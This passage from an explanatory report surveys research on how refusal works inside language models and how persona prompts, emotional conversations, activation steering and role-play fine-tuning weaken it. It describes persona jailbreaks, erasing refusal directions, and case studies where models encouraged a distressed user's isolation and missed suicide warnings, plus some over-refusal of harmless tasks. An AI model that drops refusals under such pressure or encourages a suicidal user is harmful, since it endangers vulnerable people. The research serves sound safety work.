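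It is also uncertain how much of refusal developers add after pre-training. The faint counterpart in OLMo 3 suggests that they add most of it. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kissane and others, who found that pre-trained models already refuse fairly often and that refusal directions from instruct models affect them. On that account, refusal training strengthens a mechanism that pre-training already produced. The answer may differ between model families. Either way, the model learns its facts in pre-training, and refusal training doesn't remove them.

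### One direction or several

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper claims that refusal has a *single* direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used an optimisation procedure, rather than subtracting averages, to look for any direction that controlled refusal while leaving harmless answers mostly unchanged.

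They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. On a map, suppose that moving a model's activations north makes it refuse more, and that moving them east does too. If every heading between north and east has the same effect, these headings form a two-dimensional cone. In the general case, each direction in the cone has the form

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λ below zero,

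where the *b*s are basic directions at right angles to each other and the λs say how much of each to include. Negative amounts are ruled out because they could work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen models, the larger versions supported more dimensions than the smaller ones, possibly because their longer activations have room for more distinct directions.

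Several refusal directions may share one mechanism. Two directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if erasing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions passed. Each additional one had less influence on refusal, but all had clearly more than random directions. The search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which may have limited the variety it could find, and it may have missed other regions.

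Joad and colleagues sorted requests into 11 sets by the reason for refusing them, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, incomplete requests, and requests for a chatbot to behave as if it had a body. They calculated a refusal direction for each set in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. The directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to each other than to the others.

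These different directions still had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues strengthened them. With each of the 11, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied. The direction for requests about having a body produced reminders that the chatbot was not human, the one for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm and illegality. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in both.

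Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking activations down into smaller features. A core group of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while a larger group was active in only one or two. Each refusal direction combines the core with a few specific features, so strengthening any direction also strengthens the core. When they erased the safety direction, safety refusals mostly disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, impossible or otherwise unsuitable for reasons unrelated to safety.

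*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar division within one Gemma model, between refusals of harmful content and refusals to disclose its system prompt. Switching off the features linked to one type mainly reduced refusals of that type, and the two types depended on different layers. With the direction for harmful content added, the model still refused questions about its system prompt, but in the language it normally used to refuse harmful content. So the features specific to one type of refusal can affect both whether a model refuses and how it phrases the refusal.

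This later work supports Arditi and colleagues' causal finding, since researchers using different methods and newer models could still raise or lower refusals by changing a few directions. It does not support their stronger claim that one direction accounts for refusal. The direction their method picked out is a common core that works alongside other directions and more specialised features. A measure based on one direction may therefore miss part of the mechanism, which matters for anyone trying to detect or strengthen refusals.

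Refusal occupies a small part of the model's activity, whether it depends on one direction or five, and losing it doesn't erase what the model learned in pre-training. A developer who wants the information to be absent has to address that separately, for example by filtering it out of the training data.

None of Joad and colleagues' 11 sets isolates requests about self-harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between types of risk, while refusal directions stay fairly similar. A self-harm request therefore probably triggers much the same refusal as other dangerous requests, but a partly different signal of harm. It is still unclear how reliably a model produces that signal when someone in distress asks indirectly, and finding out would require tests with such conversations.

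## How assigned personas and emotional conversations weaken refusal

A persona can suppress a model's refusals without changing its weights, whether an operator assigned the persona or a long, emotional conversation produced it.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined assigned personas and emotional conversations in three open-weight instruct models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They are not the Lu and colleagues who wrote Chai's safety papers. They first measured how far a model had moved from its usual character.

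### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, including gamer, lawyer, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked for the model's view of people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character should answer differently from an acerbic one. Another language model checked whether each answer was in character. For each role, Lu and colleagues then averaged the model's activations over the answers that passed. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model behaving as itself. The axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

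Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation across the roles).

The same kind of subtraction gave the refusal direction. To place a new reply on the Assistant Axis, researchers measure how far its average activation extends along the axis, a number called the projection. For an invented example, suppose an activation has only two values and the axis points along the first. A default reply with the activation (6, 3) has a projection of 6, and a reply in a ghost's voice with the activation (1, 4) has a projection of 1. The second value, which might reflect the topic, doesn't affect the projection.

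Subtracting one group of answers from another always produces some direction, even if the difference means little. Lu and colleagues therefore also used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the direction along which the roles varied most. In all three models, the default assistant was almost at one end of this direction, which also closely matched the Assistant Axis (cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer). Resemblance to the Assistant was therefore the largest single difference among the characters they tested.

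Much of this structure exists before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues used the axis from two instruct models to push the activations of their pre-trained counterparts towards the Assistant end while those models completed sentences such as one beginning "My job is to". The completions described helpful professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious purposes less often. In another experiment, the pre-trained version of Gemma processed role-play answers written by the instruct version, and its average activation for each role was nearly identical to the instruct model's, with cosine similarities above 0.99. This is weaker evidence because both models were processing the same text.

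Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant gets much of its personality from helpful people in the training text, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI. This fits with how Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant, as one of many characters the model can play. A prompt can still bring out the others.

### Persona prompts and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested how persona prompts affect refusals, using 1,100 pairs of system prompts and harmful questions from an existing collection of attacks that covers 44 kinds of harm. The three models produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when given the questions alone, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona prompts added. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of a sample of 200, so judging errors can't account for a gap this large.

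Those prompts were designed to defeat refusals, and each gave the model a character likely to go along with the question that followed. The figures show how much a persona can weaken refusals, but they are a poor guide to the average companion character, which may have been written only to be charming.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards the Assistant end of the axis, the rate of harmful answers fell substantially, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless response, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed most of the improvement.

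The researchers also tested less extreme characters. They paired each of the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions, then followed each of the 2,750 resulting openings with every one of 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the Assistant end in its first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model. Squaring those correlations shows that distance from the Assistant accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

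The character also affected how often the model gave harmful answers. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant persona, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. When the model stayed close to the Assistant persona, it very rarely gave harmful answers, whatever role it was assigned. Leaving that persona seems to make harmful answers possible, and the replacement character then affects how likely they are.

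A companion persona is harder to classify than an angel or a demon. In Gemma, the "romantic" role was among the five furthest from the Assistant along the direction of greatest variation. A devoted partner may be kind and still agree with the user as part of the role, as the Eliza chatbot seemed to do. Lu and colleagues don't break down their results for such roles by type of harm, so their experiment doesn't show how often a romantic persona would answer a request about self-harm.

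### Drift without an attack

A model can leave the Assistant end of the axis without being assigned a persona. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, the nature of AI, and emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist. For each subject, they invented five users with short backstories and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. A commercial language model played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt.

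During coding and writing conversations, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the normal range for the Assistant. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern held in all three models, whichever of three language models played the user. People checked that the transcripts sounded natural, but no real users took part, and Lu and colleagues recommend repeating the work with human participants.

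Therapy-like talk leads the model away from the Assistant, even though the pre-trained models associated the Assistant end with therapists. This is probably because many messages from users who confide in a chatbot would suit a close friend or a lover better than a therapist, and the model replies as a friend or lover would.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before, although the word "drift" suggests that small movements accumulate. They took about 15,000 user messages for each model and tested how well a message's content predicted the position of the reply that followed. Content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

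On this evidence, the model drifts mostly because the user's messages change, and the user is responding to what the model has written. An affectionate reply encourages the user to send a more intimate message, which makes another affectionate reply likely. The conversation can end up far from where it started even if the model carries little over from one turn to the next.

Models moved away from the Assistant persona when messages disclosed emotional pain, demanded that they describe their inner experience, or asked them to write in a particular voice. They stayed close to it when asked for technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. A request for a self-harm method is a kind of practical question, so its form might pull a model back towards the Assistant, the persona that refuses. Despair in the same message would pull the model away. The simulated conversations did not measure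 which effect is stronger.

In one case study, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which at first described its role in formal terms. Later the model claimed a special relationship with the user, while its position on the axis slowly fell. The user stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and eventually said they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama encouraged the idea instead of treating it as an emergency.

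In a similar conversation, Qwen presented itself as the user's only confidant, supported their growing isolation and missed a possible reference to suicide.

These replies resemble those La Libre found in the Eliza chatbot's logs, but the cause must be different. Eliza ran on a model without refusal training, whereas Llama 3.3 70B is an instruct model and had no assigned persona. Lu and colleagues report encouragement and missed warning signs, but they don't report that either model described a method. They present these conversations as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often a distressed user would get such a reply.

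### Keeping a model near the Assistant

If leaving the Assistant end of the axis contributes to harmful replies, keeping the model there should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with a technique they call activation capping, which adjusts the model's activations while it runs. The formula is

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0),

where *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, *h*·*v* is the projection on the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed.

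In the earlier two-number example, the axis runs along the first number. If τ is 5, a reply with the activation (3, 6) has a projection of 3, which is 2 too low, so the formula adds 2 along the axis and gives (5, 6). The activation (7, 6) has a projection 2 above τ. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula changes nothing. Despite its name, capping sets a minimum here. It doesn't change the second number, so the model can keep discussing the same topic.

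Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 recorded answers, some in character and some not. This was close to the average for the default assistant. They applied the minimum at several neighbouring layers in the later part of the network, because changing a single layer had little useful effect.

The best capping settings for Qwen and Llama cut the rate of harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some. When Lu and colleagues replayed the distressing conversations with capping on, Llama identified the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress, and both models suggested contact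 with other people.

After capping cuts harmful responses by 60%, a model that gave them to 80% of the persona prompts would still give them to about 32%, many times the rate without a persona. Lu and colleagues also tested many combinations of layers and thresholds on these prompts and reported the best, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

A different weakness of the replayed conversations is that the simulated user's messages were fixed in advance, written in response to the original, more affectionate replies. A real person might have calmed down when the model suggested talking to a friend, or might have become angry and left. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

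The researchers tested only non-frontier models without reasoning training, and they acknowledge that a single straight direction probably misses part of what makes up the Assistant. Capping is also of limited use for open-weight models because it happens while the model runs and doesn't alter the downloaded weights. A company that runs a companion app could use it, but anyone else with a copy of the model can leave it out.

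### How a compliant persona blocks a refusal

The Assistant Axis locates a persona but doesn't explain how the persona stops a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for the mechanism in two smaller instruct models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They found a direction in the activations that separates a compliant persona from a withholding one, then added it to the activations while each model responded to 313 harmful requests.

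They sorted the replies into three groups. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase of apology or refusal near the beginning. It counted as a bypass if it had no such phrase and at least one of two automatic classifiers labeled it harmful. They called the remaining replies degenerate and described them as typically incoherent or off topic.

| Model | Condition | Refusal | Bypass | Degenerate |
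|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unaltered | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unaltered | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Compliant persona added | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

Llama's refusals almost disappeared, but only about 43% of the replies that weren't refusals were harmful bypasses. Treating every such reply as harmful would therefore greatly overstate the harm.

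Even that is probably too high. A third judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for the harmful information it contained, where 1 meant only general background and 2 meant at least one significant practical detail. The altered Llama averaged 0.61, so at most about 30% of its replies can have scored 2 or more.

Some of the 56.2% of replies classed as degenerate may have been harmless changes of subject, because that category includes every reply that fit neither of the other two groups. A reply that ignored the harmful request and asked how the person was feeling would count as degenerate. The unaltered Qwen already had 25.9% of its replies in this category, and a quarter of an ordinary model's replies are unlikely to have been gibberish. With the added persona, both models also stayed coherent on all 50 harmless questions that Zhong and Li tried, so the persona did not damage them generally.

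The drop in refusals is too large to doubt, but how the persona caused it is less clear. Adding the compliant direction would not cancel enough of the refusal direction to explain the drop, because the two oppose each other only slightly. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore the refusals by strengthening the refusal direction. They had added the persona at one of the model's later layers. When they strengthened the refusal direction at an earlier layer, Llama still refused only 2.6% of requests. It refused 42.8% when they strengthened it just after the persona, and 65.5% when they did so at two later layers.

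Taking the persona out again worked better. To remove the component of an activation along a direction *v* of length 1, they calculated

new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*v*) × *v*,

which leaves a projection of zero along *v* and changes nothing at right angles to it. Removing the persona at the layer where they had added it restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, almost its original level. Removing it two layers later restored the rate to 85.9%. When they removed a random direction there instead, the rate stayed at 1.6%.

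They infer that the model had already formed a signal to refuse before the persona took effect, and that the persona then kept later layers from turning that signal into a written refusal. Removing the persona component let the signal through, so the refusal did not have to be added back. This also explains why strengthening the signal early had little effect, since the persona still blocked it later.

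The 96.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a component at the same layer where it was added keeps it from reaching the rest of the network. The refusals were therefore almost certain to return. The result from two layers later is more informative, because the model had begun to process the persona by then. Removal four layers after the persona was added restored the refusal rate only to 49.8%, probably because the intervening layers had carried the persona's influence into other directions, which the removal didn't affect.

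The experiment also doesn't show which stages of the model's processing an ordinary persona affects. Zhong and Li inserted their persona into a late layer, so it could only affect later stages. A system prompt influences activations from the first layer onwards, and it might also interfere with how the model recognises a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive jailbreaks change the model's signal of harm, so a persona written in words could plausibly affect both the recognition of harm and the later stages.

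The compliant persona was almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1 in both models, so the persona pointed slightly towards the Assistant. That makes some sense, because doing what the user asks is a large part of being a helpful assistant. It also suggests that a model can lose its refusals without drifting in Lu and colleagues' sense. Activation capping applies only when a model moves too far from the Assistant, so it might have no effect on a persona that is too obliging. Neither team tested capping on the compliant persona.

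### When a persona makes refusal more likely

A persona can also strengthen refusal. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) told models to act as a "Safety Monitor" and tested them against attempts to get past their refusals. On one of these tests, a detailed description of the monitor raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. A minimal description produced about half that gain.

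Hu and colleagues also found that the models most heavily trained to follow system prompts gained the most refusals from the safety persona. That training could also make those models more vulnerable to a harmful persona, although they don't report testing this.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that survived training, so a safety persona works only if the model still has refusals to strengthen. They tested two models that another developer had fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output, without any safety examples. Those models refused none of the attacks, whatever persona they had. A safety prompt would probably have done little to make the Eliza chatbot refuse either.

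Personas can also make models refuse when they shouldn't. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 open-weight models on harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. Each prompt mentioned one of 15 kinds of person, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. On average, the models refused the offensiveness task 14.7% of the time.

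The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Llama 2 13B refused to rate 87.4% of the texts, Llama 3 8B refused 23.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Newer Qwen models also refused less. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas have less effect on refusals as models become more capable, but refusals in their results track a model's age more closely than its capability, since the Llama model with the fewest refusals was much smaller than the two older ones. Google's second-generation Gemma models, however, made more unnecessary refusals than the first generation.

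This result is reassuring about refusals of harmless tasks, but a model that has stopped making those may still drop a refusal it needs. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues didn't test for that, because they used no harmful requests. Their prompts also asked the model to predict how a certain kind of person would label a text, which is different from telling it to speak as a character for an entire conversation.

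### Why refusals can recover over a long conversation

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that long conversations weaken refusal. The researchers had seven models, six of them open-weight, play eight fictional characters, including a vampire, a sitcom office manager and the computer HAL 9000. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than almost any real exchange in a large collection of chatbot logs.

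The researchers used two kinds of dialogue. In one, the user interviewed the character about its life, tastes and ambitions. In the other, the user asked for help with everyday things such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points in each dialogue to measure how a model behaved after no conversation, a little, or a lot. The safety test contained 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that resembled them.

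At the start, models with a persona answered more of the unsafe questions than the same models without one. As the dialogues went on, they refused more of these questions, until they behaved almost like the models without a persona. In one example, Gemma 3 27B playing the vampire answered a violent question in character at the beginning and firmly refused the same question after 102 rounds. The personas were fading over the same period, as words and phrases typical of the characters became rarer and those typical of an AI assistant became more common.

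Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured refusals but did not count harmful answers separately, which probably exaggerates the danger at the start. When asked how to attack a politician, a small Gemma model playing the office manager treated it as a question about criticising him in public. Their scoring rules count such a reply as a failure to refuse, although it contains nothing dangerous. As refusals recovered in the interview dialogues, the models also refused more harmless questions.

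In both studies, the model's original persona weakened over long conversations, and the user's messages influenced what replaced it. Lu and colleagues began their simulated conversations with the default assistant and no system prompt, and the emotional conversations moved models away from that persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues began with an assigned character, and models gradually returned to the default assistant.

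Other results support this explanation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded faster when users asked for everyday help than when they interviewed the character. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a prompt had Qwen play a criminal, and it consistently answered a series of unethical questions. After the user asked several ordinary questions that called for an explanation, the model moved back into the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

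The subject of the conversation can't fully explain this, though, because refusals also recovered during the interviews. Questions about a character's past should help the model stay in character, and in the Qwen case they did move the model away from the Assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the description in the system prompt. It may also matter that each test question came abruptly and was unrelated to the interview. If the latest message has the most influence, a blunt request for something dangerous could bring back the Assistant by itself. A request from someone who has been writing about despair for an hour would follow much more naturally from the earlier messages.

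Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI found its safeguards degrade over many turns. This fits better with drift than with recovery, but it is only indirect evidence about downloaded models, because a company's safeguards can include more than the refusals trained into a model's weights.

Neither study reproduces the conditions of a companion app. Lu and colleagues simulated emotional conversations that lasted at most 15 turns and had no assigned persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a persona and dialogues of more than 100 rounds, but only one of the 102 everyday messages mentioned feeling low. A better test would give a model an affectionate character, continue an emotional conversation for hundreds of turns, and measure how often the model gives harmful answers to self-harm requests along the way. The character's description might lose its influence over that time while the user's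 messages kept the model just as far from the Assistant. If the developer had trained the character into the weights, the model wouldn't rely on a description whose influence could fade.

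## How fine-tuning a persona erodes refusal

Training a character into a model's weights can weaken the model's refusals, even if all the training dialogue is harmless. Deleting a system prompt doesn't restore those refusals.

### Losing refusals by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues took two models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them to be more useful. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight instruct model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. The training data came from public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and each model went through a collection once. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmful-answer rate counts only answers that scored 5.

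After training on the Alpaca dataset, Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from 1 of the 330 requests to 53. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, raised Llama's rate to 12.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 23.9%. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change. For Llama, the researchers also used the training settings its developer recommended. More aggressive settings generally did more damage, but more passes through the data didn't always, probably because the model became worse at answering anything.

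Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may weaken refusals because a network can lose earlier learning when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training for helpfulness may also conflict directly with training to decline. They found that refusals weakened unevenly, with fraud, malware and economic harm among the worst-affected categories in both models. An average across many kinds of request is therefore a poor guide to how well a model refuses any one kind, including requests about self-harm.

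*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, sentiment labelling and code. Researchers now treat the loss as an established problem, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes it as given and looks for a way to repair it.

### Why character dialogue weakens refusal

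Suppose an operator wants to train the cheerful starship pilot from earlier into the model's weights. The training data is a few thousand exchanges in which someone asks about dinner, homework or the weather and the pilot answers in his own voice. As before, training lowers −ln *p*(pilot's reply | request).

Each fine-tuning example trains the model to stay in character from the first few words. Asked about dinner, an assistant might begin with a courteous offer of help, while the pilot persona begins with a joke about the ship's galley. Training makes the joke more likely and the courteous opening less likely. Refusals depend heavily on their opening words, so this training changes the part of the answer that refusal training relied on.

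The fine-tuning data also contains few or no dangerous requests, so it has hardly any examples of refusing one. The loss is then the same whether or not the model would still refuse such a request, so training doesn't specifically push the model to stop refusing, but it doesn't push it to keep refusing either.

Finally, the network doesn't keep separate weights for dinner and for danger. An update that makes the pilot's openings more likely after ordinary requests will often make them more likely after dangerous ones. To see how much this could matter, suppose that an answer can open only by declining or in character, and that the network gives each opening a score, *s*. Then

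probability of declining = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_decline − *s*_character)).

In an example with invented scores, if declining starts 4.6 points ahead of the character's score, the model declines 99% of the time. If training raises the character's score by 1 point, the model still declines 97% of the time, but if training raises it by 3.5 points, the model declines only 75% of the time. A little role-play training may therefore seem to have done no damage, while somewhat more of it does a lot.

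This explanation follows from how training works and from the earlier research on opening words. The role-play experiments described below measured how many refusals the models lost but did not trace the individual steps.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) gives some support to the second and third steps. Harmless examples weakened refusals more when the model was initially inclined to refuse them. Each of these examples teaches the model to help instead of refusing, and the change carries over to requests it should refuse. Ordinary harmless examples barely changed the average harm score, which was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after, although the experiment began with only 100 of them. The effect of an example therefore seems to depend on how the original model would have responded to it, as well as on whether it is harmless.

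Developers usually want a companion persona to be affectionate, which adds a pressure that the pilot doesn't have. According to *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training for general warmth leads a model to comply with harmful requests in a friendly tone. The paper cites an earlier experiment where training on warm replies increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by 11 percentage points. Training data from less agreeable characters produced a model that refused warmly. If that result holds more widely, a companion could be kind and still refuse harmful requests, but its developer would have to choose the training dialogue for that purpose.

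### Ninety-five characters

*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on role-play training discussed here. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct for each of the 95 English-speaking characters in RoleBench, a public collection of role-play data. Most of these characters come from films, television and books, and a few are real people. The full collection, which also includes five Chinese-speaking characters, averages about 1,700 examples per character.

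They then tested each copy on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and asked another model, GPT-4o, whether each answer explicitly rejected the request. The refusal rate was 98.46% before role-play training and averaged 74.78% across the characters afterwards. The original model failed to refuse about 8 requests, compared with about 131 for the average character. The paper reports a 24.05% fall relative to the starting rate, which is 23.68 percentage points.

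The training improved role-playing, as intended. The average RoleBench score, which measures how closely a model's answers match the wording of reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32. A developer who checked only whether the characters had become more convincing would have judged the training a success.

The 131 answers were not all harmful. In one published example, a user asks what would happen if they did something dangerous to a relative. The original model explains the danger and urges medical help. A copy trained as Gaston, the hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, laughs and brags about himself. That is a terrible reply to someone who might mean it, but it contains no instructions. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both a search for refusal phrases and a safety classifier. The two checks disagreed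 on 9,653 answers. In 92% of those disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe.

Counting refusals can also miss harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset, which OpenAI's customers could have done themselves. The model still refused most harmful requests, but some of its answers included threats and sexual insults, which the original model had not produced. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often their 95 characters gave harmful answers, so their result establishes a large loss of refusals but not how much harm resulted.

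### Villains and kinder characters

Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at ten of the characters, four with mainly good traits, four with mainly bad ones and two who were hard to classify. The villains lost the most refusals. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston refused 44.7%. The copy trained as the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%, and the one trained as a character named Queen Catherine refused 94.0%.

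Lu and colleagues saw a similar gap between a demon and an angel when they assigned the characters by prompt. Training on a villain's dialogue moves the model away from the assistant's voice, and it may also teach the model to express pleasure in or indifference to other people's suffering.

Some of the differences between characters are probably due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compared five models fine-tuned in nearly the same way and found that their harmfulness varied. Zhao and colleagues trained only one copy per character, so a gap of a few points between two characters may mean nothing. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the 70-point gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine. The researchers also say that sorting characters into good and bad is subjective.

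A decent character didn't fully protect the model. The Hawking persona's refusal rate of 88.9% is below the original model's on all three sets of harmful requests the researchers used. A devoted girlfriend or boyfriend isn't a villain either, but may not behave like Hawking, whose dialogue is that of a scientist explaining things, which is close to what an assistant does. None of the ten characters is a companion written to please the user.

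### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Zhao and colleagues repeated the ten-character experiment on two more models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used two other sets of harmful requests alongside AdvBench and averaged the refusal rates over the three.

They also trained each model in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to them.

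| Model | Before role-play training | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 83.32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 82.96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 85.69% |

With full fine-tuning, Llama lost 22 points, Qwen 13 and Gemma less than 7. With LoRA, all three lost between 11 and 12.5 points, and Gemma lost slightly more than the others, so Gemma's refusals aren't necessarily sturdier. LoRA isn't always gentler, since it halved Llama's loss but nearly doubled Gemma's. The two methods used different learning rates (the size of each training step), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA itself. A developer still can't assume that a model that kept its refusals through one kind of training will keep them through another.

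The results differed on jailbreak tests, where fine-tuning sometimes raised refusal rates. After full fine-tuning, Llama's average refusal rate fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, while Qwen's rose by about 2 points and Gemma's by about 6. With LoRA instead, Llama's fell only to 73.3%, Gemma's fell from 30.4% to 26.0%, and Qwen's still rose. Zhao and colleagues suspect that where refusal rates rose, role-play training had made the model worse at understanding disguised requests.

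### A remedy that depends on the character

Zhao and colleagues also proposed Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), a way to train a character while keeping more of the refusals. It picks out the training examples most likely to do damage, then limits how much the model may change on those examples.

To pick them, it uses the original model in three conditions: with no system prompt, with a prompt describing the character, and with a prompt that describes the character and also tells it to behave unsafely. For each training example, consisting of a request *x* and a reply *y*, it calculates two scores:

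role score = ln [*p*_role(*y* | *x*) / *p*_original(*y* | *x*)],

unsafe score = ln [*p*_unsafe(*y* | *x*) / *p*_original(*y* | *x*)].

An example counts as risky if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Suppose the original model gives a reply a probability of 0.01, which rises to 0.02 with the character prompt and 0.03 with the unsafe one. The role score is ln 2, about 0.69, and the unsafe score is ln 3, about 1.10, so the example is risky. Both scores use the same original probability as the denominator, so an example is risky whenever the unsafe instructions make the reply more likely than the character description alone does.

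A line of dialogue can be risky in this sense without containing anything dangerous. The researchers found that Gaston's selected examples were ruder and more exaggerated than the rest of his dialogue, while Hawking's showed less of his personality. The rule selected 41% of Gaston's examples and 40% of Freddy Krueger's, compared with 27% of Queen Catherine's and 20% of Hawking's. The characters who lost the most refusals therefore had the largest shares of their examples restrained.

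Training then minimises a combined loss,

*L* = *L*_role + λ*L*_KL.

The first part is the usual loss over all the dialogue, which makes the character's replies more likely. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor, but the researchers call it a cross-entropy loss, the standard name for the usual one.) The second part covers only the risky examples:

*L*_KL = Σ *p*_new(*y* | *x*) × ln [*p*_new(*y* | *x*) / *p*_original(*y* | *x*)].

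This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here grows as the new model's predictions of the risky replies move away from the original's. On a risky example, one part of the loss pushes the model towards the character's reply, and the other pushes it back towards the original model's behaviour. The number λ sets the weight of the second part, and the researchers chose it separately for each character and model.

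Llama's average refusal rate was 95.06% before any role-play training. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 72.97% with ordinary role-play training and to 87.08% with SaRFT. SaRFT recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss, but Llama still didn't refuse 12.9% of harmful requests, more than two and a half times the original 4.9%. After SaRFT, Qwen refused 91.98% and Gemma 95.15%. The characters were about as convincing as with ordinary training.

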